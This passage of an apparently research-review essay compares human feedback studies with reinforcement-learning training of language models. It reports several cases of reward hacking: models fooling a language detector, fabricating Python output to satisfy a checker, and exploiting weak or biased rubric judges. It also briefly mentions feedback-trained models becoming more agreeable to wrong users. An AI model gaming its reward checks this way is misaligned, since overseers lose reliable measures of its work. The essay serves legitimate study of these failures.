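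Rejecting right answers did surprisingly little damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so almost nothing passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at the sums.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model behaved differently when it used them. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, but a model rewarded for "python" learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. With "Certainly", the model stopped improving once nearly every answer contained the word, because the checker passed all of those answers, right or wrong.

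The share of feedback that is wrong before training does not reliably predict how well the model turns out. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and limited it to those above the right answer, or to those below it. This roughly halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

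A patterned error does less harm if the learner can't exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some faulty programs. Nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any of the three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on separate tests.

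### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training on random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards is unexpected because they are the same on average for right and wrong answers, so a model should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

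One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorised problems in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. On a different test, without such signs, scores improved only marginally. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the rewards' content can't explain which ones improved.

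Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that the base model's first score was probably too low because the test conditions did not match its earlier training. Random rewards produced a much smaller gain in a version of the same model that had already learned to follow instructions.

It is less clear how a random reward could draw out these abilities. Training programs usually clip each update, which limits how far it can change a token's probability. The researchers who ran the original experiment argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen included reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping works mainly by changing how varied the answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the push from clipping too weak to teach anything and reports gains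 in some models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a more general explanation, that random updates sometimes reinforce useful behaviour the model can already produce from the prompt. The researchers tested this by replacing the problems with random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem greatly changed the effect of training on these tokens. When they trained two models on identical answers with random rewards, one changed more than the other.

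These explanations can all be partly right, and none requires the model to learn from the reward which answers are correct. So a rising test score is weak evidence that a reward was informative, unless a random reward does clearly worse under the same conditions.

### Gaming a detailed rubric

Developers often use rubrics for tasks with no single right answer. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used medical and science rubrics averaging about 26 criteria. The judge's decisions on one answer could therefore carry up to about 26 bits of information, but the model being trained receives only the total.

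Researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three leading AI models check the results. On medical answers from before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria and the strong judge on 8%. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the model had just started earning credit.

With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising. The most common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

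A better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the medical rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this imbalance fits the decline but doesn't prove what caused it.

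Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model would exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. A short trial run could therefore make a biased rubric look safe. One way to watch for this, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to have a stronger judge from another model family mark the same answers every 20 steps.

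Reward models that give a single score have the same weakness. Of the public reward models in Razin and colleagues' tests, RM-Gemma-2B gave a policy's answers the most widely spread scores. Training on it raised its scores the most, but true quality didn't rise to match. Wide gaps between scores can come from a bias as easily as from real differences in quality.

The "python" checker gave only pass or fail and still ruined a model, so these results don't prove that detailed rewards are easier to game. Partial credit does reward small exploits, because one wrongly credited criterion raises the reward even if the rest of the answer is poor. Mahmoud and colleagues could have tested whether this matters by using an all-or-nothing version of their rubrics, but they did not try one.

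### A graded reward from six attempts

Finer feedback can also fail when it is unbiased, if the grades are based on too little checking. In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate English maths problems into five other languages and to reason in those languages. To check a translation, the model tried six times to solve the translated problem. With binary feedback, the translation earned 1 if any attempt was right and 0 otherwise. The finer feedback also compared the model's success rate with its rate over six attempts at the English original. A translation earned 1 if its success rate was less than 20 percentage points below the original's, 0.5 if it was further below but at least one attempt was right, and 0 if every attempt failed.

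A small Qwen model scored 46.8% on maths questions in the five languages when trained with the graded reward, and 47.4% when trained with the binary reward. The 0.6-point difference could easily be chance, but the extra grade did not help much. Liu and colleagues suggest that a success rate estimated from six attempts is too rough for the grades to be reliable.

For example, suppose the model solves a problem half the time and produces four perfect translations of it. By luck alone, the graded reward would give the four translations different rewards about 45% of the time, compared with 6% for the binary reward. GRPO would treat these differences as differences in translation quality. Both percentages count only problems that the model solved in English at least twice in six attempts, as the study required.

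The graded reward still contains all the information in the binary one, because counting every 0.5 as 1 turns it into the binary reward. A careful statistician would therefore never do worse with the graded reward, but GRPO can, because it uses the scores as given.

Cleaner feedback did help in the same study, up to a point. With no requirement that the model could solve the original problem, 31% of correct translations wrongly earned 0. Requiring two right answers out of six cut this error rate to 5%, and this change alone raised the final score from 44.1% to 45.8%. In the full method, requiring three right answers cut the error rate to 4%, but the final score fell from 47.4% to 45.3% because too few problems were left to train on.

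### When a finer signal is worth its errors

If true quality follows a bell curve, Cohen's figures for how much variation a pass mark preserves can be roughly compared with what a continuous score preserves when it contains random errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is s times that of true quality, the score preserves 1/(1 + s²) of the variation. The table shows how large the errors can be before the pass mark becomes the better measure.

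| Position of the faultless pass mark | Variation it preserves | Largest s at which the graded score does as well |
|---|---|---|
| At the average | 64% | 0.76 |
| One standard deviation away | 44% | 1.13 |
| One and a half away | 27% | 1.65 |
| So low that everyone passes | 0% | Any |

The five essays have a standard deviation of 10 marks. By this rule, a teacher whose marks are typically out by 5 preserves 80% of the variation, which is better than error-free pass/fail grading, wherever the pass mark is set. But if the student's next essays have a standard deviation of only about 4 marks, the same teacher preserves 39%, and error-free pass/fail grading with the pass mark at the new average would be better. The finer scale now adds mostly false precision, like the hundredths of a second that did not help Smoll's bowlers. Averaging four independent marks for each essay would halve the typical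 error and raise the 39% to 72%.

So a graded but noisy signal is most useful when the learner's performances differ widely, or when nearly all of them would pass or nearly all would fail. A clean pass-or-fail check is better when the performances are similar, the pass mark falls among them, and there is no budget for marking them more than once. A finer scale is also a poor choice if its extra grades mostly reflect a bias that the learner can exploit, because averaging repeated marks won't remove that bias.

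Developers may be able to use more than one signal. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step restored most of the progress when a faulty checker had only stopped the model from improving. When the faulty checker had made the model collapse, they needed the perfect one every second step.

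## Which findings about people should hold for language models?

Random errors in feedback shrink the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers by the same amount whether the learner is a student or a language model. Other findings depend on who is learning. A pupil may lose interest in a task after seeing a grade, but nothing in a policy-gradient update corresponds to losing interest. Asking what the explanation for a finding assumes about the learner can help us judge whether the finding should hold for a model.

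Whether a finding about people should hold for language models depends on why it occurs. If the explanation depends only on how much information the feedback carries, the finding should hold for any learner. If it depends on the learner adjusting itself by a particular rule, the finding applies to a model only if its training works the same way. If it depends on human motives, memory or social understanding, applying the finding to a model requires separate evidence. This test can't settle cases where researchers disagree about the explanation.

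### Sorting the findings

Uniform verdicts can't teach schoolchildren or language models which answers were better, because they don't contain that information. A uniform pass may still encourage a pupil, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model may still change a language model's weights, but neither effect depends on how the answers differ in quality.

For any learner, a pass-or-fail result is also most informative when the learner passes half the time, because p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, is largest at one half. But the information in a result only sets an upper limit on how much the learner can learn from it, so the most informative success rate may not be the best one for learning.

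The best failure rate depends on the learning rule. The 85% rule assumes a choice between two classes, but a language model looking for a correct proof has far more than two options, so neither the 85% nor a coach's 80% applies.

The value of a signed error, such as hearing that a throw went too far, also depends on the learning rule. Errors in an essay have no such direction, and a single reward doesn't show what to change, so policy gradient has to compare several answers. The closest counterpart to a signed error is a correct answer to imitate, because it shows which token should become more probable at each step.

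Kluger and DeNisi's idea that feedback does harm when it threatens people's self-image is about human motives, and a weight update doesn't involve a self-image. A model that reads criticism in its prompt might still imitate how people react to criticism, because it learned from their writing, so researchers would have to test for this.

Students work harder when a grade is at stake, but a language model doesn't prepare for being scored during training. Training may make its answers longer if earlier long answers received higher rewards, and the added length can look like effort.

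People may have difficulty with very precise numbers because they don't understand the units or because the last digits are mostly noise. The first problem shouldn't affect a program that subtracts one reward from another, but the second would affect models too, because noisy digits carry little information.

### Praise and silence as messages

A learner who understands why a teacher gave a reward can learn more from it than from its size alone. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether teachers rely on learners to do this. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. After each step, participants could respond with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

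Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that let a dog gain more than it lost by following the path for a while, cutting back through the garden, accepting the scolding and starting again. If praise is worth 0.5 and a scolding −0.5, a lap with four praises and two scoldings earns +1, so a dog that cared only about its total would repeat the lap forever. People did think that dogs take future rewards into account, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

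Ho and colleagues conclude that people mean praise as a comment on the last step, and expect the learner to take it that way. Their results only partly fit this conclusion, because 17 people praised correct steps while another 17 praised any step on the path, even one away from the house. The experiment also shows only what teachers expect, since it didn't test what learners infer.

Silence can be a message as well. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. In 125 of 227 cases, the trainer usually rewarded right moves and did nothing after wrong ones. In 93 cases the trainer usually responded to both, and in six the trainer mostly punished wrong moves and ignored right ones. (The paper calls these cases participants, but only 169 people took part,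 so it probably counts some of them more than once.)

Suppose the dog guesses among four directions and the trainer does nothing. What that implies depends on the trainer's habits.

| Trainer | Chance of silence after a right move | Chance of silence after a wrong move | Chance that the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards right moves | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Responds to both | 10% | 10% | 25% |
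| Mostly punishes wrong moves | 90% | 10% | 75% |

Loftin and colleagues wrote programs that make this calculation. One learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a number to maximise. In a second study, the same program succeeded in 23% of sessions, and a version that also worked out each trainer's habits succeeded in 50%. The second study recruited only dog trainers, while the first also included university students, so the original program's drop suggests that results depend a good deal on who does the training.

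An ordinary weight update doesn't involve inferring how a trainer gives feedback, but subtracting the average reward partly corrects for differences between trainers. If one of four answers is right, a trainer who only praises gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while one who only punishes gives 0, −1, −1 and −1. Subtracting the average turns both sets into +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. This doesn't work when the two trainers mark different answers in the same group, because the first gives 0 to wrong answers and the second gives 0 to right ones. A reward model trained with a record of which trainer marked each answer could learn to tell these zeros apart, much as Kagrecha and colleagues' network learned which raters were harsh.

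A model that reads feedback in its prompt has more information for interpreting it, because it has learned from text what people usually mean. It doesn't always use this knowledge well. In an example from *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a user told two leading models to "be concise" after each had written a long explanation. One shortened its explanation, while the other replied that it would keep its responses concise but left the explanation as it was.

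Klissarov and colleagues also gave models hard problems and a teacher model that could see the solution and commented on their mistakes. Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5 still failed many problems after several rounds of comments, though newer models may do better. Reinforcement learning on such conversations about mathematics raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on three other kinds of problem from 31.9% to 38.9%, mostly because of a 14-point gain on linguistic puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left the average unchanged. The researchers warn that a model trained to heed feedback might also become more willing to agree with users who are wrong.

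These experiments used explicit corrections, so they don't show whether a model can interpret praise or silence. A simple test would be to show a model several of a reviewer's past reports, all of which mention only mistakes, and then ask it to revise a draft using a new report that skips one paragraph. A model that understood the reviewer's habits would leave that paragraph unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that models draw more conclusions from what they read in context than from what they learn through weight updates. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in context or through finetuning. Models generalised more flexibly from context overall, with some exceptions. Adding a model's in-context inferences to its finetuning data helped it generalise better. Developers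 could try the same with feedback by having a model write down what a reviewer's silence implies and then training on that.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

People who learned a new aim from hits and misses often kept more of it than people who learned by watching a cursor. Language models seem to show a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate supplied answers, gives the model a target for every token, while reinforcement learning may give it only a 1 or a 0 for the whole answer. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

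| Task used for training | Fine-tuning: that task | Fine-tuning: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: that task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

The resemblance to people is loose. People drifted back to their old aim once the feedback stopped, whereas a model's weights don't change after training ends. The fine-tuned models instead lost skill at other tasks.

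Coarse feedback alone doesn't prevent this loss. Chen and colleagues had models imitate their own correct answers, so the only outside information was that each answer was right. The models still forgot a lot if they had written all the answers before training, but they forgot little or nothing if they wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise found that training only on a model's current correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did.

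They argue that what matters is how far the model's answers to the new task move from its old ones. A common measure of this distance is the KL divergence, Σ q log₂(q/p), where p is an answer's old probability and q its new one. In one of their experiments, a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any even digit if the digit shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.1 and 9 with probability 0.4. If it stops answering 9 and keeps the other two in proportion, it will answer 4 about 83% of the time and 8 about 17%, a distance of 0.74 bits. Training on labels that are always 8 would also make every answer correct, but the distance would be 3.3 bits.

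In that experiment, this distance accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version with p and q exchanged accounted for 96%. The second version accounted for 71% in language models, although Chen and colleagues didn't always find a link between distance and forgetting in their own experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the labels that would make every answer correct with the smallest possible move. These labels specified a probability for every digit, yet training on them led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so detailed feedback doesn't necessarily cause forgetting.

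They also prove, under idealised conditions, that policy gradient ends at the successful policy closest to where it started. In practice it may not, as in the earlier example where one correct answer crowded out another.

Self-distillation gives a model detailed feedback on its own current answers. One copy of the model writes an answer, and another copy, which has seen a solution or demonstration, supplies target probabilities for every token of it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, taught a model three tasks in turn this way. It kept its earlier skills, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar average scores on other tasks after self-distillation (42.4) and GRPO (41.8).

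But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got a different result when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the mathematics stage, self-distillation had raised the model's score on competition problems from 33% to 56%, while GRPO had raised it to 45%. By the end of training, the self-distilled model was back at 34% in mathematics, and its tool-use score had fallen from 49% before training to 10%. The GRPO-trained model scored higher than the starting model in every category.

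Wang and colleagues note that the copy with the solution also passes on its habits of reasoning and formatting to the other copy. They prove that such targets usually change a model more than is needed for it to succeed. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reports a similar result in a simple mathematical model, where imitating correct answers disrupts earlier learning because it also teaches a style. A reward that depends only on correctness does not favor any particular style, so its lack of detail may help in this respect.

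So training on a model's own current answers seems to explain most of the difference, provided the feedback doesn't also require changes that aren't needed for success. This can't explain the result with people, because the people who watched the cursor also learned from their own reaches. None of these studies tested the effect of coarse feedback directly, which would mean comparing a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one on a model's own answers and measuring what the model forgets.

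Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent all forgetting either. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning, but a model can also lose skills within the task it is practising. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected a model's successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and trained fresh copies on them, in the original order or shuffled. They then measured how far each copy's final success rate on each problem fell below its best. For a Llama model learning to program, the average drop was 12.4 points when the answers were in their original order and 4.3 when they were shuffled.

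The original order does more harm partly because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same verdict. Once the model solves a problem every time, that problem drops out of its training, and later updates can undo what it learned. Mixing in old successes reduced this forgetting.

### Depending on help that won't be there

According to the guidance hypothesis, people who get feedback too often come to rely on it. A model can't rely on an ordinary reward in this way, because the reward comes after the answer and never appears in the prompt. Removing the reward therefore doesn't change the model's input. The risk arises when developers put hints in the prompt or train a model to imitate answers written with access to the solution.

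*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares a DeepSeek model's answers to 100 mathematics problems with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, the model was right 30% of the time, and its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens, including 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe". With the solution, it was right 98% of the time, and its answers averaged about 1,900 tokens, including nine such words.

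The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution in view. The score on the 2024 AIME fell from 55% to 51% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20% after training on answers written with it. The answers written with the solution left out the doubts and checks that a model needs when it has no solution to follow. They were also only about a sixth as long, so the missing checks may not fully explain the larger drop.

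Hints in the prompt are closer to what the guidance hypothesis describes. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a correct answer depends on a hint by comparing its probability with and without the hint. The natural logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the correct answers the model writes with the hint, is the hint reliance. A suggestion to try factorising should have low reliance, while a hint that gives the factors should have high reliance. They prove that

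success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−reliance)

If a model succeeds 60% of the time with a hint and the reliance is 0.7, it must already succeed at least 30% of the time without the hint. If the reliance is 5, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.4%. The formula also implies that any hint that raises success from 1% to 60% has a reliance of at least 4.1, however well it is worded. The hints that help most on hard problems therefore come with the weakest guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the model as it is now, so it doesn't show how much the model will learn from the hinted answers.

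*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) addresses reliance on hints by changing what the model trains on. The model first tries each problem alone, then again with part of the solution in the prompt as a hint. If the second answer is better, the model learns to give that answer to the original prompt, without the hint. The hint grows by one segment after a round in which every attempt fails, and shrinks by one after a round with any success. With eight attempts per problem, the paper's formula implies that hints start to shrink on average once about 8% of attempts succeed.

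Other researchers have also found that the amount and timing of help matter. In *Scaf-GRPO* (2025), performance fell by 4.9% when the model got the most concrete hint immediately and by 5.7% when it never got that hint. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a method that gradually withdraws hints during training, much as a fading schedule does for people.

### What the analogy is for

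Research on people adds no evidence about a model once engineers can run the same experiment on the model itself. Studies of bowlers or schoolchildren can't show what GRPO will do, however many there are, and a resemblance between people and models can mislead, as it does with forgetting.

Research on people can still suggest experiments that engineers might not think of. Phan and colleagues took their schedule from research on tutoring, which had found that too little help leaves students stuck and too much lets them stop thinking. Only experiments on models can show whether the schedule works for them.

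In Butler's study of comments and grades, pupils followed a comment much less often when a grade came with it. Researchers could also test whether models do this by putting a written comment on a draft into a model's prompt, with or without a score, and counting how often the model follows the comment when it revises. If models did the same as pupils, developers would have a reason to leave scores out of prompts, even if Butler's explanation, which is about motivation, doesn't apply to models.
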